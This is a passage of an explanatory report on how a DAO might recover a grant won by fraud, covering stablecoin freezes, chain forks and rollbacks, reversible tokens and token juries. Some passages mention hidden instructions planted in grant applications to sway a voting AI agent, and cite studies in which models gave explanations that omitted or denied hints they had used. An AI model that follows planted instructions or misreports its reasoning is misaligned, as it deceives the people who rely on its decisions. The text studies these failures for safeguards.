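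The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) reports that the informal vote passed with almost 91% in favour and the rest abstaining. According to Bankless' *Arbitrum DAO Approves $70M ETH Release Despite Court-Imposed Restraining Order*, 35 more days of procedure remained. The ether therefore couldn't have moved before mid-June, about eight weeks after the freeze. The plan also changed. Aave Labs, KelpDAO and colleagues (2026), in *[Constitutional] AIP*, proposed sending the ether to a company called Aave LLC to hold while a court considered creditors' claims to it.

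The public procedure did let people check the details. During the binding vote, a participant in *[Constitutional] AIP* noticed that the transaction would move 0.05 ETH less than the frozen address held. The difference was only about $115, but it was unexplained and could have mattered in a legal dispute.

### The council's second freeze

The council used the same method in October on part of the Binance money, moving 8,426 ETH and 74.6 million ARB from the hackers' address. This was worth about $31 million, or half a percent of the total theft, at the prices in Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026), an AI-written news report. Basis Desk adds that the forced transfers used up the next transaction numbers at the address, which invalidated any transactions the hackers had signed in advance with those numbers.

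On 5 November, Binance asked Arbitrum's members to return the assets. 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026) reports Binance's estimate of 49 days for the process and notes that the listed stages add up to about 46. The difference is the three-day delay before voting.

CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that by 2 December holders of 160.6 million ARB had voted in favour, more than the 150 million required. Voting was due to close on 4 December, followed by a wait of at least 18 days, so Binance could not receive the assets before 22 December, nearly eight weeks after a single transaction froze them. Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen Binance Hack Assets* adds that legal restrictions could delay delivery further. Binance has offered to cover the legal costs and liabilities of the council members, the Arbitrum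 Foundation and the developer Offchain Labs, with no limit.

It makes sense for a freeze to be fast and a release slow, since giving money to the wrong person is hard to undo. But someone whose money the council froze by mistake might have to go through the same slow release process. Submitting a binding proposal requires at least 1 million delegated ARB, so a small project would have to find a large delegate to sponsor its proposal and then persuade enough voters to take part.

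### Should a council have this power?

The main argument for the council's freeze is speed, since a vote would have taken weeks and the Kelp attacker could have moved the ether in minutes. The council also didn't keep the money or choose who should receive it. Blockworks' *Arbitrum Token Transparency Filing* notes that members can remove people from the council, which gives them some control over it. Council member Griff Green, quoted in Frances's *Arbitrum Freezes $71M in ETH Linked to Kelp DAO Exploit*, said the decision followed "countless hours of debates" on technical, practical, ethical and political questions.

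Most critics on Arbitrum's forum accepted that this freeze was right but worried about the next one. Robby Greenfield, who replied to the announcement, pointed out that a function that can impersonate any address isn't restricted to thieves' addresses. The council later removed the function, but could add it again with the same nine signatures. Other members asked who can request a freeze, what evidence the council needs, and whether it had acted at the authorities' request. The council said only that law enforcement had provided input on the attacker's identity.

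The critics are right to want rules, though the power was not new. Anyone who can replace a blockchain's core contracts can probably find a way to move its users' money. Nine signers could still abuse the power if the criteria were published, but members would recognise abuse more easily and have a reason to vote the signers out. Any four of the twelve signers can also stop a freeze by refusing to sign.

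A DAO that an applicant has deceived should not count on this remedy. The council's emergency power is for security emergencies, and so far it has used that power against hackers who had taken hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A six-week-old grant that the DAO's own agent signed looks more like a dispute. If the council intervened in one dispute, the losing side in every other dispute on Arbitrum would ask for the same help.

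### What Tether and Circle require

According to BlockSec, Tether's terms allow it to freeze tokens when the law requires it or when Tether considers it "prudent". In practice, a freeze often follows a police request, which typically starts with a victim's report. Tether said in 2026 that it works with more than 340 law enforcement agencies and freezes assets linked to illegal activity at their request. BlockSec's *1.26 Billion Frozen USDT Blacklisting on Ethereum and TRON in 2025* says that in urgent cases Tether has acted on an informal email, with formal documents to follow.

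Circle is stricter. A 2024 version of its policy allows a block in only two situations. One is a threat to the security, integrity or reliability of the USDC network, such as the theft of Circle's own keys. The other is a legal obligation, such as an order from a court or government authority with jurisdiction over Circle. In April 2026, Gizmodo's *Circle CEO Addresses Lack of Stablecoin Freezes During Crypto Thefts* reported that Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, had said the company would not freeze USDC without a court order or direction from law enforcement.

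Even a police request may not be enough to get the money frozen. ICIJ's *Crypto giant Circle rebuffed efforts to help scam victims, police say* describes complaints from New York prosecutors that Circle had refused to freeze tokens without a court order. A Milwaukee County detective told ICIJ about more than a dozen cases in which Circle declined a request or the court order came too late.

Circle moved faster after the Binance theft. Coin Insider's *DOJ Seeks $1.1B USDC Forfeiture Linked to Binance Hack* reports that Circle blocked the addresses voluntarily, before a court issued a restraining order on 12 November. Investigators may have asked it to act, or it may have seen such a large theft as a threat to its network. A DAO reporting a fake grant application is unlikely to get the same treatment.

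The companies' records show how much their policies differ. MPost's *AMLBot Publishes 'Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025' Report* (2025) puts Tether's freezes on two major blockchains at $3.29 billion across 7,268 addresses, while Circle froze $109 million across 372. Tether's larger token supply explains part of this roughly 30-fold difference in money frozen, but probably not most of it.

Under US law, stablecoin issuers must be able to carry out a "lawful order" to freeze or destroy tokens. *Seizure of Frozen Crypto Wallets on Circle* quotes the definition, which covers orders from a court or an authorised federal agency. The order must identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable precision and be open to review or appeal. A DAO's vote that an applicant lied is not a lawful order, even if it is unanimous.

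Issuers have good reasons not to freeze money on request. CryptoSlate's *Circle's USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny after blocked wallets* reports that Circle froze 16 operational wallets in a sealed civil case and was criticized for blocking legitimate businesses. MPost mentions a lawsuit over 44.7 million USDT that Tether froze at the request of Bulgarian police. If issuers froze funds on a DAO's word alone, an honest team that had fallen behind schedule could lose access to its payroll for months.

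### Frozen money may not come back

Tether can destroy the tokens at a blocked address and issue the same number to the victim or the police. It says it has frozen more than 7 billion USDT and returned about 1.2 billion this way, or roughly 17%. Without the recent Binance freeze, the share would be about 22%. Some of the unreturned USDT is tied to cases still in progress, and some was frozen under sanctions, where there may be no victim to repay.

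Circle says it can't move USDC out of a blocked address. In the Binance case, it has agreed to leave the old tokens blocked and issue new ones to the US government, but only after a court orders forfeiture, which transfers ownership to the government. The government would then have to take another step to pass the money on to Binance. Robinson estimates that reissuing frozen stablecoins could take weeks or months, because issuers want a clear legal basis for deciding who owns them. Coin Insider's *Binance Reports $6.5B Worldwide Freezing Order* says that, as of mid-November, Binance had not disclosed how much of the frozen $2.85 billion it had received.

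A much smaller case in Wisconsin is more relevant to a deceived DAO. Around May 2025, a stranger texted a man in Walworth County, led him to believe they were in a relationship, and persuaded him to put savings into a fake investment platform. In August a county court ordered Circle to freeze about 381,000 USDC, which Circle did immediately. In December a judge ordered it to cancel those tokens and issue new ones to the sheriff. Circle said that it couldn't do this and that the court lacked jurisdiction, and prosecutors charged the company with a misdemeanour.

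The victim had authorised the payment himself, as the DAO's agent did, and this did not prevent a freeze. The money was still in USDC when the court acted, up to three months after the first message. But months after the freeze, he still didn't have it back. New York prosecutors allege that Circle has a financial reason to delay, because it earns interest on the reserves behind frozen tokens. Circle later agreed to issue replacement tokens in the Binance case, which makes future victims more likely to get their money back if they can get a forfeiture order.

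### A $600,000 grant, 45 days later

What the DAO can obtain on day 45 depends on where the money has gone.

| Where the money is | Who could freeze it | What the DAO would need | Prospects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In USDT at a private address | Tether | A police request, or strong evidence sent directly | Good for a freeze; slow for a return |
| In USDC at a private address | Circle | Usually a court order | Fair, if the money stays there until the order arrives |
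| In an exchange account | The exchange | A prompt report, probably followed by police or court papers | Fair for whatever the customer hasn't withdrawn |
| In ether on Arbitrum One | Arbitrum's Security Council | An emergency that nine members recognise | Very poor |
| In ether or bitcoin in a private wallet on its own blockchain | Nobody | A freeze isn't possible | None until the money moves somewhere else |

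The grant isn't too small to freeze. In the 30 days to 8 April 2026, BlockSec counted 962 wallets that Tether had frozen, holding $228 million, an average of about $237,000 each and less than half of the grant. US prosecutors also pursue amounts like this. *Verified Complaint for Forfeiture in Rem*, from the U.S. Department of Justice, seeks about 868,000 USDT stolen from at least three victims. *United States uses civil asset forfeiture to recover nearly $1.7M for victims*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Virginia, announced that the office was returning the proceeds of an investment scam to the victim.

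Fraud is harder to prove because the blockchain shows only a payment that the DAO approved, so the evidence has to come from the application. The copied code and invented team members in the example would help prove it, but a missed deadline alone would not.

The 45 days are probably the biggest problem. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the money is still somewhere a company can freeze it, a 50% chance that the company acts in time, and a 60% chance that frozen money eventually comes back. The DAO would then recover, on average, about 7.5% of the grant, or $45,000. If only 20% of frozen money comes back, which is closer to Tether's record so far, the figure falls to $15,000. These probabilities are guesses, but even with fairly generous ones, the DAO loses most of the money.

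Trying to freeze the money is still worthwhile, because tracing the payment and sending a few reports takes little effort. The DAO should trace the money and contact the issuers, exchanges and police before it posts anything on the forum. Otherwise the recipient may read the accusation and sell the stablecoins before they can be frozen. Members could authorise a guardian in advance to make these reports privately, then publish them once a freeze is in place or a few days have passed. The guardian should need stronger evidence to request a freeze than to suspend the agent, since a mistaken freeze could stop an honest team's work.

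The DAO could also improve its chances of recovering the money by watching each grantee's address from the day it pays. Honest teams often sell stablecoins to pay salaries, so a transfer to an exchange is weak evidence of fraud, but a transfer of the whole grant to a mixer within an hour is worth investigating. If an alert about such a transfer exposed the fraud on day 1, and the chance that the money was still within reach was, say, 80%, the expected recovery under the first set of guesses would rise from $45,000 to $144,000.

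## Reversing the transfer on the ledger

If nobody can or will freeze the $600,000, members might ask the people who run the blockchain to reverse the transfer. If enough of them install software that changes the ledger's record, the money moves regardless of who holds the key.

A rollback returns a whole blockchain to an earlier state, which erases every later transaction. The operators stop adding blocks, agree on the last good one and restart from its balances. An irregular state change edits chosen balances and leaves other transactions in place. Developers publish an upgrade that lists the accounts and the destination, and the software moves the money at a set block without the owner's signature. Both usually require a hard fork, which is a change to a blockchain's rules that splits the chain in two unless all operators adopt it. A reversible token avoids this because its contract can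 undo recent transfers.

| Method | Who must agree | What it undoes | Who else it can hurt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rollback | Nearly all the chain's operators, and in practice the big exchanges | Every transaction since the chosen block | Anyone who was paid, traded or moved money off the chain in that time |
| Irregular state change | Nearly all the chain's operators | The balances of chosen accounts | Anyone whose money has mixed with the disputed funds, and everyone if the chain splits |
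| Reversible token | Judges whom the token's rules appoint | One transfer, followed through later ones | Later recipients, and holders who must wait before selling |

### The DAO

The best-known irregular state change took place on Ethereum in 2016, after an attack on an investment fund called The DAO. The fund had raised about 11.5 million ether. Members could leave by "splitting" their share into a new fund, called a child DAO. On 17 June, an attacker called the split function again from inside a split that was still running, and so collected the same ether many times. The attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, then worth around $50 million, into a child DAO.

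The fund's rules happened to hold the money there. In *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin wrote that the attacker couldn't withdraw any ether for at least another 27 days or so. He described a proposed software change that would block withdrawals after that without reversing anything, leaving time to discuss how to repay members. Meanwhile, a group of friendly hackers used the attacker's method to take back some of the ether (Fortune, 2016).

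In the end, Ethereum went straight to a hard fork. Under the plan described in *To fork or not to fork* (Wilcke, 2016), the software would list the accounts of The DAO and its children, and at block 1,920,000 move all their ether to a recovery contract. Members could then exchange every 100 tokens for one ether. A poll of ether holders determined whether Geth, one of the main programs that operators ran, would support the fork by default, though each operator could override that setting. Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* reports 87% in favour at its last check.

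The fork happened on 20 July, 33 days after the attack and, by Futurism's account, a day before the deadline. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that it had moved about 12 million ether and that roughly 85% of miners (the operators who then produced Ethereum's blocks) were on the new chain. The fork moved over three times the amount stolen because it also collected the ether that friendly hackers had rescued. About 4.5 million ether had already gone back to members.

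*EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017), a technical record of the DAO fork, classes the fork as an irregular state change. This is more accurate than Fortune's description of it as a "full rollback" of the malicious transactions, because a true rollback would also have erased a month of everyone else's payments.

Some people objected to the fork and kept running the original chain, now called Ethereum Classic. In *Onward from the Hard Fork*, Buterin (2016) explained that everyone who had held ether before the split now held the same amount on both chains. But a payment signed for one chain could also be valid on the other, so someone who sent ten ether to a shop might lose ten of the other coin too. Buterin advised anyone who wanted to use the second coin to first separate the two balances with a special contract.

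A chain split copies every stablecoin token, but the issuer has only one dollar in reserve for each original, so it can't back both copies. If a chain split over the $600,000 grant, the issuer would have to choose which chain's tokens to honour, and most users would probably follow its choice. An issuer that wanted to help the DAO could block the recipient's address without a fork.

The DAO's members also had two advantages that a deceived community would probably lack. They saw the theft while it was happening, and the ether then sat in known accounts for weeks.

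### Parity's locked ether

Less than two years later, Ethereum's community refused a request that looked easier to grant. In November 2017, a bug in Parity Technologies' wallet library, shared code that many wallets relied on, had made about 513,000 ether unspendable. No thief held the money, and no rival claimed it.

*EIP-999* proposed restoring the library with a patched version that nobody could take over or destroy. One participant in the discussion thought this less bad than the DAO fork or a separate proposal for a general recovery procedure. But a critic argued that recovering the ether would shift value away from other holders, damage Ethereum's reputation and let a privileged minority decide which transactions count. The critic thought people who wanted reversible transactions should choose an application that offered them. Opponents also cited the result of a coin vote, which the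 proposal's author did not endorse.

Brave New Coin's *Parity Tech has ‘no intention of splitting Ethereum’ over 513,000 stranded ETH* reports that Parity then promised not to go ahead if it would split the chain. But Parity's Jutta Steiner later told Fortune (2019) that a recent upgrade had improved Ethereum's tools, which strengthened the case for repairing damage from before those tools existed. She acknowledged that returning the ether would still take another hard fork.

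The claim about shifting value is narrowly true, since locked ether makes the rest slightly scarcer, but it seems a weak reason to leave people without their savings. The worry about precedent is a stronger objection, because if a bug is enough to justify a fork, operators have to decide whose bugs deserve one. A fraudulent grant would be even harder to decide, because the recipient can claim to have earned the money, and operators would have to judge whether that was true.

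### The Bybit theft

In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion, mostly in ether, from the exchange Bybit. Several well-known industry figures, including Arthur Hayes, a co-founder of the exchange BitMEX, called for a rollback of the Ethereum chain. Ethereum developers rejected the idea. Tim Beiko, who coordinated much of their work on upgrades, argued that The DAO was a poor comparison.

One reason was that the Bybit ether was already moving. The DAO's stolen ether had been stuck in a location that developers could specify in advance, but a fork against the Bybit thieves would have had to target accounts that changed by the hour. Ethereum was also far more connected to other systems by 2025. A rollback would have cancelled loans, trades and transfers to other chains without returning the dollars and bitcoin that people had received in exchange.

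Bybit also resembles a deceived DAO more closely than most hacks do. The attackers tampered with the wallet software so that Bybit's own keyholders saw a harmless transaction on their screens and signed the transfer, which was valid under Ethereum's rules. That $1.5 billion theft did not lead to a rollback, so a $600,000 grant has no chance of one on the same chain.

### Sui returns the Cetus money

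Smaller blockchains have been more willing to act. In May 2025 hackers robbed Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, and some of the money was frozen in two accounts on Sui. Cetus asked for a vote on taking it back. The Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* explains that each validator's vote would count in proportion to its stake, the tokens locked up with it. The foundation excluded its own stake from the vote.

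The vote could last seven days, but it could end after two if the remaining stake could no longer overturn a "yes" result. It would pass if more than half of all stake voted yes or no, and more stake voted yes than no. A little over 25% of the stake could therefore have approved the seizure, but 90.9% voted for it. The Defiant reports that less than 1% of validators voted against and that the vote ended after two days, allowing about $162 million to be restored.

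The upgrade was narrower than the Arbitrum council's temporary function, which could impersonate any sender. The upgrade let a chosen address act for the hackers in exactly two transactions, one for each of their accounts. Developers would write and publish both transactions in advance. The money then went to an account that needed four of six signatures. Cetus, the Sui Foundation and the security firm OtterSec held two keys each, and OtterSec would sign only if a payment matched the published plan.

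Sui's validators could do this within about a week of the theft because the money was already frozen. Cetus planned to cover the rest of the loss with its own treasury and a loan from the foundation.

### Gnosis Chain

The theft from the exchange Balancer in November 2025 led to a smaller recovery. The Defiant's *Gnosis Hard Fork to Recover Balancer Funds Sparks Debate on Immutability* puts the total loss at $128 million across several blockchains. Operators of one of them, Gnosis Chain, froze $9.4 million with a soft fork, which tightens the rules without requiring everyone to upgrade. Returning the money required a hard fork, scheduled for 22 December. Batycka's *Gnosis Chain activates hard fork to recover $9.4M frozen during Balancer exploit* confirms that the hard fork went ahead, but puts the total loss at $116 million.

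Philippe Schommers, Gnosis's head of infrastructure, said the fork depended on validators choosing to install it, but he also warned that anyone who failed to follow the majority would face penalties. A validator who disliked the fork but expected others to accept it therefore had a financial reason to accept it too. This makes wide adoption weaker evidence of agreement than a vote would be.

Supporters thought it would be irresponsible to leave users' money frozen when the chain could return it. One wrote that "choosing not to act is not neutrality". A critic wanted a strict framework for any future intervention, and another observer said the soft fork had already damaged the chain's immutability. Schommers argued that the hard fork didn't alter the chain's history. This is correct, because the old blocks are unchanged, but most holders probably care more about whether someone can take their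 balance without their signature. Schommers seemed to recognise this, saying Gnosis was working towards a future in which nobody has that power.

### Flow's abandoned rollback

Later that month the operators of another blockchain, Flow, planned a real rollback and then abandoned it. On the night of 26 December 2025, an attacker copied tokens that the software should have made impossible to copy, creating almost 88 billion counterfeit FLOW. According to Flow's post-mortem (Flow, 2026), the first warning came about two hours after the attack began, when the transfers still looked like a wealthy holder selling, and validators halted the chain nearly four hours later. By then about $3.9 million in real value had been moved to other blockchains.

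One option was to restore the chain to a point before the attack, which would have erased the counterfeits along with about six hours of everyone else's transactions. MEXC reports that Alex Smirnov of deBridge, a bridge the attacker had used, said the rollback could do far more damage than the attack itself and urged validators not to support it until Flow had answered some questions.

The main problem was with bridges. Suppose an honest user moved $1,000 from Flow to Ethereum during those six hours. The bridge took the money on Flow and paid out $1,000 on Ethereum. After a rollback, the user would have the money on both chains, and the bridge would have lost $1,000. Someone who had moved money the other way would have lost it, because the rollback would erase the payment they received on Flow but not the one they had made on Ethereum. Exchanges that had accepted deposits would face the same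 trouble.

Flow dropped the idea of rolling back the ledger and kept all legitimate transactions. Validators restricted 1,060 accounts that had handled counterfeit tokens, then gave a governance council temporary power to seize and destroy the counterfeits. Most of those accounts belonged to people who had only traded in markets the counterfeits had entered. Many got full access back within a day, but others waited longer. Flow (2026) reported on 30 January that the council had destroyed 87.4 billion counterfeit tokens.

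The targeted repair worked partly because the counterfeit tokens were worthless and nobody had a good claim to keep them. It couldn't recover the $3.9 million, which the attacker had already moved to other chains and laundered. A fraudulent grant paid in genuine stablecoins would be much more like the $3.9 million than like the counterfeit tokens.

### Juno

All of these cases began with a hack or a bug. In 2022 the Juno blockchain's community did something closer to punishing a deceitful applicant. Members accused one large holder of gaming Juno's original token giveaway by collecting through many accounts. The holder disputed this, but the community voted to take the tokens.

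The upgrade then sent them to the wrong place. Wang, Wang and Boneh (2022), in *ERC-20R and ERC-721R*, report that the destination address contained a typo and that the funds, worth $36 million, were lost. (A further upgrade could in principle have moved them again, since the validators had shown they could move tokens without a key.)

Juno's members had time to read the proposal, and its validators had time to check the code, but the change still went through with the wrong address. The error would have been easy to catch if the destination's owners had been required to prove they held its key by signing a short message before the vote. Members should want that check for any ledger change that moves money.

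The vote itself is harder to fix. Token holders were judging someone whose loss could benefit them, and they had to decide whether collecting through many accounts was fraud or clever use of loose rules. If a DAO asked a chain's validators to reclaim a grant, they would have to settle a similar question.

### Tokens that can be reversed

Wang and colleagues wanted to build reversal into tokens so that victims wouldn't need a fork. Their ERC-20R modifies ERC-20, the standard that most Ethereum tokens follow. A transfer stays reversible for a short dispute window, such as four days. Each account has two balances, one for money still in the dispute window and one for money past it.

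A victim who wants to reverse a transfer posts evidence and a deposit. A panel of judges drawn from a pool decides within a day or two whether to freeze the tokens. If the judges reject the request, the victim forfeits the deposit. If they approve it, a trial follows, which could take weeks or months. The contract returns the frozen tokens to the victim if the victim wins, and otherwise releases them to the people who held them.

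By the time the judges act, the recipient may have sent the tokens elsewhere, so the contract has to follow them. It starts at the first recipient's address and calculates

Frozen(a) = min(τ(a), B(a))

Passed on(a) = τ(a) − Frozen(a) − burned(a)

Here τ(a) is the amount the contract is looking for at address a, B(a) is the recent balance there that the contract can still freeze, and burned(a) is any recent money that the holder has destroyed, for instance by redeeming it for cash. The contract then looks for the remainder at the addresses that a has paid since the disputed transfer. It starts with the latest payment and limits the amount it looks for at each address to what that address received. The whole search runs in one transaction, so nobody can move tokens during it.

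Suppose the DAO had paid its $600,000 in such a token, and members discovered the fraud on day 2. The applicant had already sent $150,000 to Ben, then $150,000 to Carla. Ben had sent $50,000 of his to Dana. None of them had received any other money recently.

| Address | Amount sought | Recent balance | Frozen | Passed on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicant | $600,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
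| Carla | $150,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 | $0 |
| Ben | $150,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Dana | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 |

The four freezes add up to $600,000. Wang and colleagues prove that the contract always finds the full amount if no one has burned any tokens and there are no earlier freezes.

The result can still seem arbitrary. If the applicant had also received $100,000 from an unrelated customer that week, the contract would freeze $400,000 at the applicant's address and only $200,000 elsewhere. Carla would still lose access to $150,000, because her payment was the latest. Ben would have $50,000 frozen, and Dana nothing. Wang and colleagues argue that no division is the correct one, since nobody can say which tokens in a mixed balance came from the victim. But the freeze could still seem unfair to Carla if she is a designer who did honest work for the applicant.

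### What a dispute window would do for a grant

Four days is too short for the fraud in the example. If detection takes 45 days on average, as assumed earlier, members would discover only about 9% of frauds within four days. The contract cannot freeze a transfer after the window closes, so if the judges need two days to decide, members have only two days to notice the fraud, and the share falls to about 4%.

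A longer window would make the token awkward to use. Someone selling ether for a reversible token would either wait until the window closed, when nobody could take the token back, or charge for the risk. Wang and colleagues note that two reversible tokens can trade for each other immediately, because reversing one payment can lead to reversing the other. They expect more tokens to become reversible as a result. Until that happens, an honest team with a 60-day window might wait two months to turn its grant into ordinary money for salaries. It could still pay anyone willing to accept the reversible token, so the window is slightly better than a 60-day timelock.

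The grounds for reversal are also too narrow for this case. Anyone requesting a freeze must show that an "unauthorized transfer" took place, but the DAO's agent authorised this one. A community that wanted to use the design for grants would need to add fraud by the recipient to those grounds. Judges would then have to decide whether the recipient had committed fraud, which is much harder than deciding whether someone stole a key.

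Some earlier designs let the payer alone decide whether to reverse a payment. One 2018 draft that Wang and colleagues discuss let the sender recall a payment within 30 days, so a dishonest client could receive a month of work and then take the money back. Lossless, a company that offered protected versions of existing tokens, let people who spotted a hack freeze one address, and the company then decided whether to return the money. Adding judges protects the recipient but makes reversal slower.

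The idea has led to more research but apparently little use. *R-Pool and Settlement Markets for Recoverable ERC-20R Tokens* (2023) examines how to exchange these tokens before their window closes. A market for them would help honest grantees who need cash early, but a fraudster could also sell there and leave the buyer with the disputed tokens. The large stablecoins still rely on their issuers to block addresses, and a DAO that wants a reversible token today would probably have to issue its own.

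### Undoing what an agent did

People who design AI agents use "rollback" in a broader sense. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan and colleagues, proposes standard ways to void or undo an agent's actions after the agent malfunctions or is hijacked. Banks and some other services can already do this for certain transactions. Chan and colleagues suggest that people might also make contracts on the understanding that a rollback is possible, as a grantee would by accepting a reversible token.

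*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes the procedure as restoring the agent to a saved checkpoint, then taking a compensating action for every step that has already had an effect. A DAO can easily restore the agent, but the compensating action for a grant is a return payment, which only the recipient can sign.

Few agents have the tools to reverse a transfer, even though this is the easy part of correcting course. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep a memory between tasks, and only 27 included any rollback mechanism. That count combines three different operations, so the number that could undo a payment is presumably lower.

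Chan and colleagues warn that users may monitor their agents less carefully if they expect to be able to undo mistakes. This could matter a great deal in DAOs, where most members already don't read proposals. If members have a 5% chance of undoing a fraud, and counting on that chance leads them to catch 10% fewer frauds beforehand, they will usually end up worse off.

### When a grant could justify changing a chain

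The $600,000 grant is about 6% of the sum that Gnosis Chain's validators recovered. On a large chain, the work alone could cost more than the grant. If 2,000 operators each spent three hours testing and installing the change at $100 an hour, their labor would cost $600,000, not counting the effect on exchanges or the risk of a split.

A rollback would be even harder to defend. In January 2026 Flow was processing over 3 million transactions a week. At that rate, going back 45 days would erase more than 19 million transactions to recover about three cents for each. An irregular state change would leave those transactions in place, but developers would first have to find the money, and after 45 days much of it may be on other chains or with people who sold something to the applicant in good faith.

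Reversing one transfer would also invite requests from other DAOs, just as a reversal by Arbitrum's council would. Refusing every request is a simple rule, and it means validators don't have to judge whether a late project is a fraud.

The decision could be different on a small chain that a community runs mainly for its own service, where the people who vote on the treasury also choose the validators. With 20 validators, the same three hours of work would cost $6,000. Suppose $250,000 of the grant is still in the applicant's account on that chain, and someone independent has found that the team never existed. A fork to return the money could be reasonable if the upgrade names the exact account and amount, the applicant has had a chance to answer, and the DAO has proved it controls the destination address.

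Even then, outsiders may trust the chain less. If its token has a total value of $50 million, a 1% fall would cost holders $500,000, twice what the fork recovered. The fall should be smaller if the community published its rules for taking money back before it made the grant. But a community writing such rules could put them in the grant contract, which would let it cancel an unpaid instalment without a fork.

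## Deciding whether it was fraud, and hearing appeals

Before a DAO cancels a grant or asks an exchange to freeze an account, somebody has to decide that the project deceived the agent. In the example this is fairly easy, because the team doesn't exist and the project's code came from someone else. Many cases will be harder, since a team that lied and a team that failed can both end up with no product and no money.

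### What the accuser has to show

A DAO can write its own test for fraud into the grant terms. A sensible test, similar to the one a judge would apply, requires that the applicant made a statement they knew was false, the agent relied on it, and the DAO lost money as a result.

| What to show | Best evidence | What an honest team might answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A false statement | The application, compared with outside records | It was a forecast, or it was true at the time |
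| Knowledge that it was false | Messages, edited documents, similar applications elsewhere | A contractor copied the code without telling us |
| Reliance by the agent | The agent's saved inputs, instructions and logs | The agent would have approved us anyway |
| Loss | The payment trail and whatever the team delivered | The money paid for real work that didn't succeed |

The hardest part is usually proving that the team knew its claim was false. If an applicant invented team members, proving they don't exist also proves that the applicant knew. But a team that claimed 10,000 users may have miscounted, and a promise to launch in June is a lie only if the team never meant to keep it. The payment trail helps a little, for instance if the whole grant went straight to a mixer.

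The DAO doesn't have to prove all four parts for every remedy. It could reserve the right to cancel unpaid instalments over any important false statement, even an innocent one, and use the word "fraud" only when the applicant knew the statement was false. The terms should also ban hidden instructions to the agent, because an application can contain them without making any false claims about the project.

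How sure the judges need to be depends on what happens next. If acting against an honest project would do harm A, and clearing a fraudulent one would do harm B, it makes sense to act when the chance of fraud is above

A / (A + B)

If holding back a $100,000 instalment would cost an honest team $10,000, the DAO should hold it back when the chance of fraud is more than about 9%. If publicly calling the team fraudsters would do $400,000 of damage to an honest business, but save other communities $100,000 if the team is fraudulent, the DAO should do so only when the chance of fraud is more than 80%.

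### What the agent's explanation proves

To show that the agent relied on a false claim, the accuser needs a record of what the agent read. The voting agent that Capponi and colleagues built takes its inputs in a fixed format, which for a forum discussion includes a link and scores for stance and sentiment. If a DAO kept only those fields and someone later edited the thread, nobody could tell what the agent had seen. A DAO should save the full documents and publish a digital fingerprint of them at the time of the decision, so that neither side can swap them unnoticed later.

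The agent's written justification is weaker evidence than it looks. An agent might write that it approved a grant because of the team's experience when the deciding factor was something else in the application. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which leave out a factor that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite a factor that did not influence it.

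Researchers test for incomplete explanations by adding a hint to a question. If the model changes its answer to match the hint, they check whether its explanation mentions the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In one case, the prompt for a trigonometry problem suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation ending in 4, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models denied seeing a hint they had used.

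Some newer models do much better. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran the same kind of test on 12 models with downloadable weights and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, with a later DeepSeek model scoring highest. A keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' hidden reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers users see. A DAO that saves only the published justification could lose most of the evidence, so it should choose a model whose hidden reasoning it can keep.

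These tests used planted hints, mostly in multiple-choice questions, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge a warning that such tests can overstate the problem. The explanation may still point reviewers to a claim worth checking, but it shouldn't be the only proof of reliance.

Reviewers can get better evidence by rerunning a saved copy of the agent on the original application and on a version that replaces the false statement with the truth, then comparing the approval rates. If the copy approves the original 90 times in 100 and the corrected version 30 times in 100, about two-thirds of the approvals depended on the falsehood. Deleting the statement would be a worse test, because the agent might reject any application that doesn't list a team.

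### How a token jury works

Once the evidence is ready, someone has to judge it. The DAO's own members are a poor choice, since they get the money back if they find against the project. One alternative is a token jury, in which strangers put down deposits for the chance to judge disputes. The best known is Kleros, on Ethereum. Lesaege, George and Ast (2021), in *Kleros*, describe the procedure:

1. The grant contract names Kleros as its arbitrator in advance and lists the possible rulings, such as refunding the DAO or paying the project.
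2. When a dispute begins, one or both parties pay the jurors' fees, and both can submit evidence.
3. People who want to serve deposit a token called PNK. The system draws jurors at random, with better odds for those who deposited more.
4. Where voting is secret, each juror first submits a scrambled version of their vote and reveals the vote only after everyone has committed.
5. The ruling with the most votes wins. Jurors who chose another ruling lose part of their deposit, which goes, together with the fees, to those who chose the winner.
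6. A party that disagrees can appeal to a new jury of twice the size plus one, so three jurors become seven, then 15.

The contract settles every round's rewards according to the final ruling. If a juror casts the only first-round vote for an outcome and that outcome wins on appeal, the juror collects all the fees and lost deposits from the first round. This gives jurors a reason to vote against an obviously mistaken majority.

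A jury like this controls only the contracts written to enforce its rulings. It can order a refund from escrow, but it can't recover money the project has already taken.

*Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023) counts more than 1,500 Kleros disputes since 2019, some of them about Gitcoin grants, and fewer than 50 at a rival, Aragon Court. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* noted in 2020 that nobody had studied the error rate of Kleros's juries, and there still seems to be no good measurement of it.

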